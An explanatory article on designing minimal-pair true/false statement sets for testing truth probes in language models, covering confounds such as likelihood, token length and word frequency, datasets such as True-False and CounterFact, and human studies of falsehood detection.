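# Minimal-pair test sets for factual truth: how true and false statements are matched so that only truth differs

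## What a truth signal is and why unmatched statements can mislead

A minimal-pair test set for factual truth is a collection of paired statements about the world, one true and one false. The statements in each pair are otherwise as alike as their author can make them. They share a sentence frame, use the same sort of words, and are both believable until someone checks. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives the example "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet".

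Researchers use such sets to test claims about language models, the systems that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Over the past few years, several groups have reported that a language model's internal state differs depending on whether the statement it has just processed is true or false. If that holds up, it offers a way to flag a model's falsehoods without looking up every fact. But true sentences also differ from false ones in other ways, such as being written down more often. When the true and false statements in a test also differ in familiarity, researchers can't tell from a good score which of the two differences they have found.

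### What a model computes for a statement

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) lists probabilities from OPT-6.7b, an openly available model from Facebook, of about 3 in ten billion for "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" and about 5 in a trillion for "Kevin Durant is a baseball player", which makes the true sentence about sixty times more probable.

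Length distorts such comparisons, because every further token multiplies in another number below one. Perplexity corrects for this. For a statement of N tokens, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, define it as

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

where u_i is the i-th token. In words: take the logarithm of each token's probability, average, flip the sign and undo the logarithm. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a joint probability of 1/64 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had faced four equally likely options at every step. Lower perplexity means more expected text. Rare words and odd spellings still push it up. When Azaria and Mitchell misspelled the player's name as "Kevin Duarnt", the probability of the sentence fell by a factor of more than a hundred billion,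 though the fact was the same.

To compute these probabilities, the model passes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which Vicidomini describes as an updated summary of the text so far. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which recurs in this literature, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers usually record the list at the last token or the closing full stop, because by then the model has processed the entire statement.

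### Probes, truth signals and their scores

Nobody can interpret 4,096 numbers by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts a label, here true or false. The experimenter runs labelled statements through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the activations at one layer, then fits the probe on some of the statements and tests it on others. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a non-linear probe uses a small neural network instead. Researchers used probes to study other properties before they studied truth. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed their use on linguistic properties and pointed out a limit that also applies to truth probes. A successful probe shows that activations correlate with a property, but does not show whether the model uses that property.

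A truth signal is any number computed from a language model that should be higher for true statements than for false ones. Candidates include a probe's output and sentence probability. Another comes from a method called P(True), in which the experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question about whether the statement is true or false, then compares the probabilities of the two answers.

The usual score for a truth signal is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as one half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false combinations,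 so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy, the share of statements labelled correctly, also depends on a cut-off, so it can be low even when the signal ranks statements fairly well.

Azaria and Mitchell tested a classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. Using the model's last layer, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 0.62. It labelled roughly 70% of the sentences true, when fewer than half were. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.87 increased accuracy to 0.71. They thought these results might indicate that the classifier accepts any sentence that seems plausible.

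### When oddness passes for falsehood

A test might contain a hundred true statements of the kind encyclopaedias repeat, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and a hundred false ones nobody would write, such as "Paris is the capital of oxygen". A detector that responds to truth would rank every true statement above every false one, for an AUROC of 1. A detector that contains no geography and responds only to odd combinations of words would get the same score. They would still tie on ten thousand statements of the same kind. Only statements for which truth and familiarity disagree can distinguish the two detectors, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which sounds right but is false.

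Azaria and Mitchell tested a few statements of this kind. The table shows the output of a probe on layer 28 of OPT-6.7b, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| Statement | Label | Sentence probability | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | false | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| The world is round and rotates | true | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.62 |
| Jennifer Aniston is not an actress | false | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08 |
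| Jennifer Aniston is a female person | true | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.64 |
| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | false | 4.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | true | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.05 |

The false statement has the higher sentence probability all three times. The probe does better, so it cannot simply be a copy of sentence probability. In the last row, however, a single rare word, "basketeer" (a basketball player), was enough to push a true statement far to the false side of the cut-off. With so few hand-picked sentences, neither observation is strong evidence.

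In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 assigns them. A probe trained on such statements could therefore score very well by tracking what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", such as the tie between "Beijing" and "China", rather than truth. Two 2026 papers, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, still treat likelihood as a possible confound of truth probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early-layer activations appear to capture surface features, which limits the reach of probes trained on them.

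### The minimal pair in linguistics

Linguists who study language models faced a similar difficulty with grammar, which they address with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one controlled element. For example, "The cats annoy Tim" is grammatical and "The cats annoys Tim" is not. Only the verb ending differs, so a model's preference for either sentence must come from that ending.

The standard collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets, called paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each, covering 12 areas of English grammar, from subject-verb agreement to where "ever" can appear. A script generates the pairs by filling linguists' templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Scoring requires no probe, because a model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, the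 best of the four models in the original study, got 81.5% of pairs right, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words got 61.2%, so neighbouring words alone are often not enough to identify the acceptable sentence. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) scores the same pairs by log probability per token, which is equivalent to choosing the sentence with the lower perplexity.

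Probability is a fair measure here only because the sentences are matched. Warstadt and colleagues accept it as a stand-in for acceptability provided the two sentences do not differ in length or vocabulary. Their script occasionally produces sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) faults their dataset, BLiMP, for implausible semantics. Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so the implausibility cancels out and the grammatical difference remains.

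### From grammar to truth

That defence fails when the two sentences are meant to differ in truth. Changing "annoy" to "annoys" leaves the described situation as it was, but changing "star" to "planet" makes a different claim about the Sun, which can change the sentence's plausibility as well as its truth. The test writer therefore has to choose a word that makes the sentence false but equally believable.

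Truth labels are also harder to get than grammar labels, because a competent speaker can judge grammar from the sentence alone, but judging truth requires checking facts about the world. The model must also have learned the fact, or there is no signal to find. Azaria and Mitchell mention Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town that a model might well place in Niger. If the training text didn't include the town's location, a probe's failure to separate "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" from "Tiztoutine is in Niger" reflects a gap in the model's knowledge and is not evidence about how the model handles truth.

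### The True-False dataset

Azaria and Mitchell built their True-False dataset in 2023 because they couldn't find a collection of plainly true and false statements that covered several separate topics. It has 6,084 sentences: 1,458 about cities, 876 about inventions, 930 about chemical elements, 1,008 about animals, 1,200 about companies, and 612 about general scientific facts.

Azaria and Mitchell generated all but the scientific facts from tables with one row per item, such as the elements with their atomic numbers, symbols and standard states. They put an item and one of its properties into a fixed sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". For a false statement, they used the value from another row picked at random, giving "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and drew again if the two values were the same. The scientific facts came from ChatGPT, which also supplied an opposite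 for each. Two annotators checked them, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 that either annotator questioned.

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six so that it could not rely on patterns peculiar to one topic. On activations from layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, its mean accuracy was 0.83, ranging from 0.69 for elements to 0.92 for cities. The same classifier scored 0.54, barely above chance, on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 20 probes per layer and got within 0.002 of both averages. The measurements are therefore sound, but it is less certain what they measure.

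Random replacement can produce implausible statements. Servedio and colleagues cite "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and Azaria and Mitchell's list of examples includes a whale with "a long, tubular snout" that digs for termites, evidently another animal's description. Readers can reject these without recalling a particular fact because the combinations are so strange. The problem is smaller for some properties. An element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, so even a wrong value sounds plausible.

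Testing a probe on a held-out topic does not rule out that it has learned oddness rather than truth. If false statements tend to be odd in every topic, a probe that has learned to detect oddness in five topics will also detect it in the sixth. The BERT comparison does not rule this out either. Llama 2's activations evidently contain useful information that BERT's lack, but that information could be a more precise measure of oddness. Azaria and Mitchell also shuffled the labels at random, and accuracy on the training data for OPT-6.7b dropped from 86.4% to 62.5%. This is evidence against plain memorisation, but not against the probe having learned oddness, which is a real regularity in the data.

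Still, absurdity probably doesn't fully explain the differences between topics. The animals topic includes absurd statements about flying zebras, yet it was the second hardest, at 0.78. Azaria and Mitchell attribute the differences to how much training text covers each topic. The dataset can't be used to decide between their explanation and others.

Later results are mixed. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that the method fails to generalise "in very basic ways", for instance to statements containing "not". Haller and colleagues tested a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found that a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) each reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original sentences. All three scores fell as typos, inverted word order and translation made the wording less familiar, even though Haller and colleagues retrained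 the probes on the altered text. Some of that decline may have occurred because the model could not understand garbled sentences. Servedio and colleagues changed the falsehoods instead, rebuilding the dataset with fillers of lower perplexity.

The two statements in a usable pair must match in structure, vocabulary and plausibility. They need the same frame and about the same length, so that their form doesn't hint at the label. They need to draw on the same vocabulary, so that a classifier that sees only the words stays near chance, as *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found on most of Marks and Tegmark's sets. They also need to be equally plausible, so that someone who had never learned the fact would have no reason to doubt one more than the other.

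## Building a pair: the sentence template and the swapped word

A test writer usually starts from a table of facts, as Azaria and Mitchell did. Each row has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lyon", "is in" and "France". A script replaces the object to make the false statement. It can do this thousands of times a second, so most of the work is deciding what the script may combine.

### Choosing the relation

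Each subject needs exactly one correct answer, because otherwise a script that swaps in a different answer will sometimes write a true sentence and label it false. For example, "Germany shares a border with Poland" is true, but so is "Germany shares a border with Denmark". *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) uses this example to criticise LAMA, an older collection of factual test sentences that counted "Denmark" as an error. The BEAR dataset measures how many facts a model has learned by filling a template with several candidate answers and checking whether the model gives the correct statement the highest probability. Although this is not a test of a truth signal, it also requires alternatives that are definitely false.

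Two people independently reviewed 234 relations, discussed their disagreements, and kept 78. They dropped a person's place of residence because it changes over time, and the material an object is made of because Wikidata, the public database behind their table, often lists only the main components. This last problem is easy to miss, since a table may show one answer per subject only because nobody has entered the others.

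The name of a subject can hint at the answer. "The Apple Watch is made by Apple" repeats a word, unlike its false partner, so Wiland and colleagues removed subjects whose names resembled the answer. Marks and Tegmark left city-states out of their list of cities, which avoids sentences such as "The city of Singapore is in Singapore". Language models do use such hints. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced how a model recalled the maker of Windows Media Player and found that the word "Windows" was decisive.

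### The template and the true filler

Marks and Tegmark's template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", puts the swapped word last. This is useful because the activations at each token in a GPT-style model depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations for "The city of Lyon is in" are the same in the true and the false statement, so any difference must arise at the country name or after it. If the country came first, as in "France is the country that contains Lyon", the activations would differ at every later word too.

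The same arrangement makes the two statements' probabilities easier to compare. The shared opening contributes the same factor to both, so the statement with the more probable ending is more probable overall.

Marks and Tegmark took their true fillers from Geonames, a public list of the world's cities. They kept cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, in widely recognised countries, whose names were unique on the list. The last condition excludes names like Valencia, which belongs to large cities in both Spain and Venezuela. For another set, built on the template "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", they started from a list of common words and their translations. One of the two, a Spanish speaker, then deleted by hand the words with several acceptable translations.

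### Choosing the false filler

The false filler should belong to the same category as the true one, so that a country replaces a country and a language replaces a language. Drawing fillers from a database doesn't always guarantee this. Wiland and colleagues found that Wikidata's entries for a country's head of government sometimes contained a job title, "president", instead of a person's name. They used GPT-4 to flag answers that stood out, then decided case by case how to handle them.

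Even when the swapped word comes from the right category, choosing it carelessly can make a word appear more often in true statements than in false ones. Suppose a table lists 100 cities, with 20 in China and two in each of 40 other countries. If the script picks each false country at random from the list of countries, "China" will appear in 20 true statements and only about two false ones. A classifier that labels every sentence ending in "China" true would be right about 91% of the time on those sentences, without using any information about where the cities are.

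Marks and Tegmark therefore drew each false country in proportion to its frequency among the true statements. In the example, this raises the expected number of false statements about China from two to about 16, not the full 20, because China can't be the false country for a Chinese city. Rearranging the countries already in the table, instead of drawing new ones, removes the remaining imbalance.

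### Balanced rotation

The true statements in a test set might place Lyon in France, Seville in Spain, Turin in Italy and Porto in Portugal. Moving each country to the next city on the list, and Portugal from the end back to Lyon, produces the false statements. Every city and country then occurs once in a true statement and once in a false one.

A score could add a value for the city to a value for the country. The values might reflect how common each name is, or any other property of the individual words. In the table below, the cities have the values 2, 1, 3 and 0 in order, and France has 4, Spain 1, Italy 2 and Portugal 3.

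| City | True country | Score | False country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | France | 2 + 4 = 6 | Portugal | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Seville | Spain | 1 + 1 = 2 | France | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Turin | Italy | 3 + 2 = 5 | Spain | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Porto | Portugal | 0 + 3 = 3 | Italy | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Mean | | 4 | | 4 |

The two means are equal, and they would be for any other choice of values. Write a(i) for the value of city i, b(i) for the value of its true country and b′(i) for the value of its false country. Then, for n cities,

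$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(i)+b(i)\big)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(i)+b'(i)\big)$$

because the false countries are the true countries in a different order. If every true statement scored above its partner, the true mean would have to be higher. So no score of this kind can get every pair right.

It can still get most of them right. The score in the table ranks three of the four pairs correctly, each by a margin of 1, and gets the Seville pair wrong by 3. In a single ring of a hundred cities, suitable values could get 99 pairs right and one wrong by a large margin. Exchanging countries between two cities at a time prevents this. Suppose Lyon and Seville trade countries. If the score gives France a higher value than Spain, it gets the Lyon pair right and the Seville pair wrong, and if Spain has the higher value, the reverse happens. Unless the two countries tie, the score gets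 exactly one of the two pairs right.

In a real table, where many cities share a country, the writer can shuffle the column of countries until no city is paired with its own country, as long as no country fills more than half the rows. This balancing lowers what *How High Is 0.6?* calls the "floor", which is what simple inputs already predict without the model's activations.

Rotation balances single words but not combinations of words. Lyon and France occur together in ordinary text far more often than Lyon and Portugal, so a score that only counts how often two names appear together would rank all four pairs correctly. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85, even though they had roughly balanced the countries. For the Spanish translations, the correlation was 0.95. To weaken it, a test writer has to choose more probable falsehoods or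 add negated statements, for which the correlation is often negative.

### Checking the form of the two statements

Some fillers don't fit the frame grammatically. "Utrecht is in Netherlands" is true but ungrammatical, while "Utrecht is in France" is false but grammatical. The article therefore belongs in the filler, as in "the Netherlands", "a star" and "an asteroid". Fillers must also match the frame in number: "The currency of Mexico is the pesos" is ungrammatical, even though it names the right currency.

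Length in tokens is harder to judge by eye. Wiland and colleagues ran the names of 194 United Nations members through the tokenisers of several language models. The case-sensitive version of BERT split 32% of the names into multiple tokens, the case-insensitive version 27%, and RoBERTa, a related model, 88%. "Togo" is two tokens in one version of BERT and one in the other. Two country names can therefore have the same length in one model and different lengths in another, so the writer has to recount tokens for every model tested.

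A mismatch in length changes the model's starting vectors as well as the sentence's probability. As Meng and colleagues describe, a GPT model starts at each token by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. If the false filler is three tokens longer than the true one, the final full stop comes three positions later and so has a different starting vector. If false fillers tend to be longer, a probe could learn to detect late full stops.

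Word frequency needs a similar check, because a model may give "France" a higher probability than "Liechtenstein" after almost any opening. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) discusses such effects of surface form on token probabilities and recommends consistent formatting, including the space before a word. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) describes choosing words from comparable frequency ranges in the training text for tests of grammar, and the same precaution applies to tests of facts.

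Rotation balances article, length and frequency across the whole set, since every country name appears equally often in true and false statements, but it does not match these properties within each pair. Throwing out the mismatched pairs after rotation can upset the balance. Deleting the Lyon pair from the table above, for example, would leave France with only a false statement and Portugal with only a true one. It is safer to sort the fillers into groups with the same article, token count and rough frequency, and then rotate within each group.

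### Keeping pairs together when training a probe

Both statements in a pair should go in the same set, either training or testing. Vicidomini does this by splitting the data by pair rather than by statement, since separating a pair would leak its topic from training into testing.

Marks and Tegmark describe training on a random 80% of a dataset. If such a split picks statements one at a time instead of keeping pairs together, about four out of five test statements will have their partner in the training data. This leak may even make a probe look worse than it is. A probe that has memorised "Lyon" as a sign of truth from "Lyon is in France" will tend to mislabel "Lyon is in Portugal" in the test. Marks and Tegmark's main results avoid the problem because each probe was tested on datasets other than the one it was trained on.

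Rotation also links pairs to each other, because "France" now occurs in both the Lyon pair and the Seville pair. If the writer swaps countries only within small groups, each whole group can go into either the training set or the test set. The test set then contains no cities or countries from the probe's training data.

### Where to read the signal

Researchers can read the activations at the last word or at the full stop after it. To find the most informative point, Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 two example statements, one marked TRUE and one FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards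 TRUE.

Copying had an effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activations at the end of the statement hold information about its truth, and they used the activations at the full stop for most of their work. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models showed this pattern clearly, but the 70-billion-parameter model showed it for cities and not for Spanish translations. The best position from which to take activations can therefore depend on both the model and the template.

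Reading activations at the last word instead has a drawback, because that is the word the writer swapped. Marks and Tegmark noticed that these activations sometimes clustered by word, with all the sentences ending in "China" grouped together, whether true or false.

Vicidomini, an independent researcher, measured the effect in a July 2026 preprint on small models, most with one to three billion parameters. He compared statements with and without a final full stop, always reading the last token. As a check, he used the embedding layer, which holds each token's starting vector before the model has computed anything from context. If both statements end in the same full stop, their last-token vectors are identical at this layer, so the AUROC must be 0.500. Without the full stop, the last token is the swapped word, and the AUROC averaged 0.534 over six models. This small advantage can only come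 from the identity of the final word.

The size of the leak is uncertain. The AUROCs of individual models ranged from 0.480 to 0.549, and Vicidomini puts the sampling error of a single AUROC on 250 pairs at about 0.022. The full stop made a much larger difference when he compared a full linear probe, which can use every number in the activations, with a score based on a single direction. The probe's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it. In one model, the gap disappeared when the full stop was absent.

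Without the full stop, these models can appear to store truth along a single direction, which Vicidomini argues mostly reflects the final word. His explanation is plausible, but he does not rule out that information about truth is more concentrated at the word that makes the statement true or false. Either way, the directions he found with and without the full stop were more than sixty degrees apart, so a probe trained on one kind of sentence can't be assumed to work on the other.

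A shared full stop removes the leak only before the first layer. From then on, attention can copy information from earlier tokens to the full stop, possibly including which country was named, so the fillers still need balancing.

### Why swap a content word instead of adding "not"

If every false statement contained "not" and no true one did, that word alone would be enough to identify the false statements. Swapping a word avoids this problem, although inserting "not" would be easier. "The Sun is not a star" requires no table of alternatives and no check that the replacement isn't also correct.

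Vicidomini gives two further reasons for swapping a content word instead of negating the sentence. Negation has its own effect on a model's activations, and a pair that differs in both negation and truth cannot separate the two effects. The added word also lengthens the sentence and shifts everything after it by at least one position, so the tokens in the pair no longer line up. He therefore keeps both statements in a pair affirmative and studies negation separately, using true and false statements in both affirmative and negated form.

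### Subtracting one statement from the other

Pairs also allow a simple calculation: subtract the activations of the false statement from those of the true one. What the two have in common disappears. To see what remains, suppose that the activations at the full stop were a plain sum of a part m for the template, a part for the city, a part for the country, and a part t that is present only when the statement is true. For Lyon, the subtraction would give

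$$(m+a_{\text{Lyon}}+b_{\text{France}}+t)-(m+a_{\text{Lyon}}+b_{\text{Portugal}})=b_{\text{France}}-b_{\text{Portugal}}+t$$

The template and the city cancel, but the difference between the two countries remains. Averaging over the whole rotation removes this difference too, because each country is added once and subtracted once, leaving only t. This average equals the mean of all true statements minus the mean of all false ones, which is the direction Marks and Tegmark use for their mass-mean probe.

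Real activations are not plain sums, but even if they were, one kind of unwanted information would remain after the subtraction. If the activations also encode how familiar the combination of Lyon and France is, that part will be larger in the true statement of nearly every pair. Neither subtracting nor averaging will cancel it, so the calculation cannot separate it from t.

Vicidomini combines the differences in another way. He looks for the direction along which they are largest overall, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. For differences d₁ to dₙ, it finds the direction v of length one that maximises

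$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v\cdot d_i)^2$$

Because of the square, swapping "true" and "false" within a pair doesn't change the result. The method therefore needs truth labels only once, at the end, to decide which way the direction points. In tests on held-out pairs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, while a full linear probe reached 0.989.

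With the square, however, differences between countries no longer cancel over a rotation, because squared terms can only add up. A few large differences can then determine the result. Vicidomini found a version of this problem in an earlier analysis that pooled eight relations and used sentences without the final full stop. For the Qwen model, the overall direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for one relation, which continent a place is on (a cosine of 1 means identical directions). He concluded that the relation with the largest and most consistent differences can dominate the result. With mixed material, it is safer to compute a direction for each relation first and then compare them.

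### CounterFact

Many truth tests take their pairs from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test a method for changing a single fact inside a GPT model. They needed false statements to write into the model. After each edit, they checked whether the model had adopted the new "fact", whether it still gave that answer when the prompt was reworded, and whether related facts had stayed the same.

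The dataset has 21,919 records, about 645 for each relation. Each record contains a subject, a prompt, the true object and a false one. In one record, the prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the true object is Ankara and the false one is Glasgow. The record also has two rewordings of the prompt and ten prompts about other subjects that share the true answer, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which is also based in Ankara. Meng and colleagues took the facts and the prompt templates from a collection called ParaRel. They chose each false object by a weighted random draw from the answers that ParaRel lists for the same relation, so the false answer for a university's headquarters is always another place.

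CounterFact's records need work before they can serve as truth tests, because they provide prompts and objects rather than finished sentences, and some combinations don't form a sentence that can stand alone. Marks and Tegmark kept those that do, used both the true and the false version, and added a full stop, which gave them 31,960 statements. One is "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish". The relation is a problem here because a person can know more than one language. Rudbeck, a seventeenth-century scholar, also wrote in Latin, so a version meant to be false that named Latin would be true. Other records are unclear, such as one that Meng and colleagues mention in which a man "plays pastoral". The database means a kind of music, but the prompt doesn't indicate this. A test writer also has to rebalance the objects after dropping records, and check that the model knows the facts, many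 of which are obscure.

Likelihood is a bigger concern. Meng and colleagues wanted edits that would be hard to make, so they aimed for false objects that a model would initially give a lower probability than the true ones. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object the higher probability in only 22.2% of 7,500 records, and GPT-J, a larger model, did so in 16.3% of 2,000. Choosing the more probable statement would therefore pick out the true one in about 78% of pairs for GPT-2 XL and 84% for GPT-J. A truth probe has to do better than that on the same model and pairs before its score is evidence of anything beyond likelihood.

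The record about Gazi University passes every check of form, because Ankara and Glasgow are both cities, neither needs an article, and the sentence reads well with either. But a reader who has never heard of the university could guess from its name that it is more likely in Turkey than in Scotland.

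## How plausible falsehoods differ from absurd ones

Gazi University is in Ankara. If the false answer is Glasgow, a reader can reject it by guessing from the name that the university is in Turkey, without knowing anything about the university itself. If the false answer is Istanbul, the name doesn't help. If it is "Tuesday", the reader doesn't need to know anything about Turkey or Scotland either.

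### A scale of falsehoods

The table lists five ways to complete "The city of Lyon is in ___".

| Filler | Grade | The least a reader needs in order to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| France | true | |
| Switzerland | false but close | the fact itself: which side of a nearby border Lyon is on |
| Japan | false but of the right kind | a rough association, such as a French-sounding name |
| Tuesday | false and of the wrong kind | the categories of the words: a day is not a place |
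| although | meaningless | grammar |

Anyone who knows that Lyon is in France can reject all four wrong fillers, but a person can reject "Tuesday" without ever having heard of Lyon.

Random replacement rarely produces close falsehoods. France borders eight countries in Europe, so a script that replaces "France" with a country picked uniformly at random from the world's other 190 or so will choose one of those eight only about 4% of the time. Most of its choices will be on another continent.

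There are no sharp boundaries between the grades of falsehood. The flying zebra from the True-False dataset is a borderline case. "Flying" is the right kind of filler if the slot accepts any way of moving, but the wrong kind if it accepts only ways hoofed animals can move.

Fillers of the wrong kind, such as a day in place of a country, also make statements hard to label. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call phrases such as "baking a cake inside a sigh" inconceivable because nobody can evaluate them in any possible world. If they are right, "Lyon is in Tuesday" is not false in the way "Lyon is in Japan" is, and a test writer who labels it false takes a side in an old dispute over whether such sentences are false at all.

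### Truth, plausibility, typicality, possibility and probability

A statement is true if it matches the world, and plausible if people would readily accept it before checking. Typicality is how common the thing described is, and possibility is whether the laws of nature allow it. Text probability is the probability a language model computes for the statement's words.

These properties usually go together, so people confuse them, but for any two, a statement can have one without the other. "The atomic number of oxygen is 9" could not be true, because an atom with nine protons is fluorine by definition, but it sounds plausible to anyone who hasn't memorised the periodic table. Chilling a drink with snow, an example from Hu and colleagues, is possible but not typical. "Some mammals lay eggs" surprises people, but it is true because the platypus and echidnas do.

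Of the five, text probability mixes in the most other factors. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) list grammar, word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge among its influences. It is also an unreliable measure of typicality, because people write about what is worth reporting and rarely mention ordinary events such as somebody breathing.

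Researchers don't use the word "plausible" uniformly. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) acknowledge that plausibility comes in degrees, but for their experiments they call a statement plausible if it is factually true. To test whether models judge an argument by its conclusion instead of its logic, they built 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), with conclusions such as "Some dogs are canines" (true) or "Some dogs are cats" (false). Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labelled every valid argument with a true conclusion as valid, but only 61% of the valid arguments with a false conclusion.

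Inside the models, the direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" resembled the direction that separates "true" from "false". Their average cosine similarity was 0.53 to 0.64, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 for two unrelated concepts.

The definition rules out plausible falsehoods and implausible truths. "No mammals lay eggs" would count as implausible because it is false, although many people would accept it. The results therefore cannot show whether the models confuse validity with truth or with believability. This matters little in a study of logical reasoning, but a minimal-pair test for truth has to separate truth from believability.

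### How people reject false sentences

In 2004, neuroscientists in Nijmegen compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "The Dutch trains are yellow/white/sour and very crowded." People in the Netherlands know that the trains are yellow, so they can tell that the version with "white" is false. "Sour" describes tastes, which trains don't have. Thirty people read 40 sentences of each type, one word at a time, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers measured the N400, a negative swing in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context poorly.

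Both wrong words produced a larger N400 than "yellow". The effect began at about 300 milliseconds for both and was only slightly larger for "sour". This contradicts the idea that people work out what a sentence means before comparing it with what they know. The two kinds of error did affect brain rhythms differently, with false words such as "white" increasing fast gamma activity and category errors such as "sour" increasing slower theta activity.

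The readers in this experiment knew the facts. Someone who had never seen a Dutch train would presumably still stumble over "sour" but read past "white". The two kinds of falsehood take different knowledge to detect, even if a reader who has that knowledge notices both equally fast.

Context can also make an absurd word fit. In a cartoon-like story about an amorous peanut, "the peanut is in love" produced a smaller N400 than "the peanut is salted". Whether a word is the wrong kind for its sentence therefore depends on the setting, which is the ordinary world when a statement is tested on its own.

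Weil and Mudrik (2019), in *Detecting Falsehood Relies on Mismatch Detection between Sentence Components*, asked how people reject a sentence such as "macadamia are berries". People might recall that macadamias are nuts and compare "nuts" with "berries", or they might notice that "macadamia" and "berries" don't belong together. Only the second method works for some falsehoods, such as "Soap is edible", because there is no correct answer to recall.

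Weil and Mudrik tested whether people need the correct answer to reject a false sentence. They showed people a picture for half a second and then a sentence to judge as true or false. Before "trains run on highways", the picture might show railway tracks, a highway or a television test pattern. If people need the correct answer, a picture of tracks should help them reject the sentence.

Showing people the correct answer did not clearly help them reject false statements. In three experiments, with data from 79, 98 and 105 people, correct rejections were 83, 104 and 126 milliseconds faster with a picture of the false answer than with a test pattern. With a picture of the correct answer, they were 47, 34 and 38 milliseconds faster, and none of these gains was statistically significant. In a fourth experiment, 100 people saw a word instead of a picture. Rejections were 167 milliseconds faster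 when the word was the subject of the sentence, such as "trains". They were 42 milliseconds slower when it was the correct answer, and this slowdown was at the edge of statistical significance.

Weil and Mudrik conclude that people detect falsehood from a mismatch between the parts of the sentence. Their data support this as one way people detect falsehood, but are weaker evidence that the correct answer plays no part. The three small gains are all in the same direction, and a picture of a highway may help partly by making the word "highways" quicker to read.

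The sentences were also easy. Participants judged about nine in ten correctly, and many of the false versions were far from the truth, such as "Peas are triangular". Weil and Mudrik point to a harder case. "Cows drink juice" and "cows drink milk" are both false about what cows normally drink, but cows and milk are closely associated, so readers need another strategy to reject the second sentence. "Lyon is in Switzerland" is like the milk sentence because the two names don't clash.

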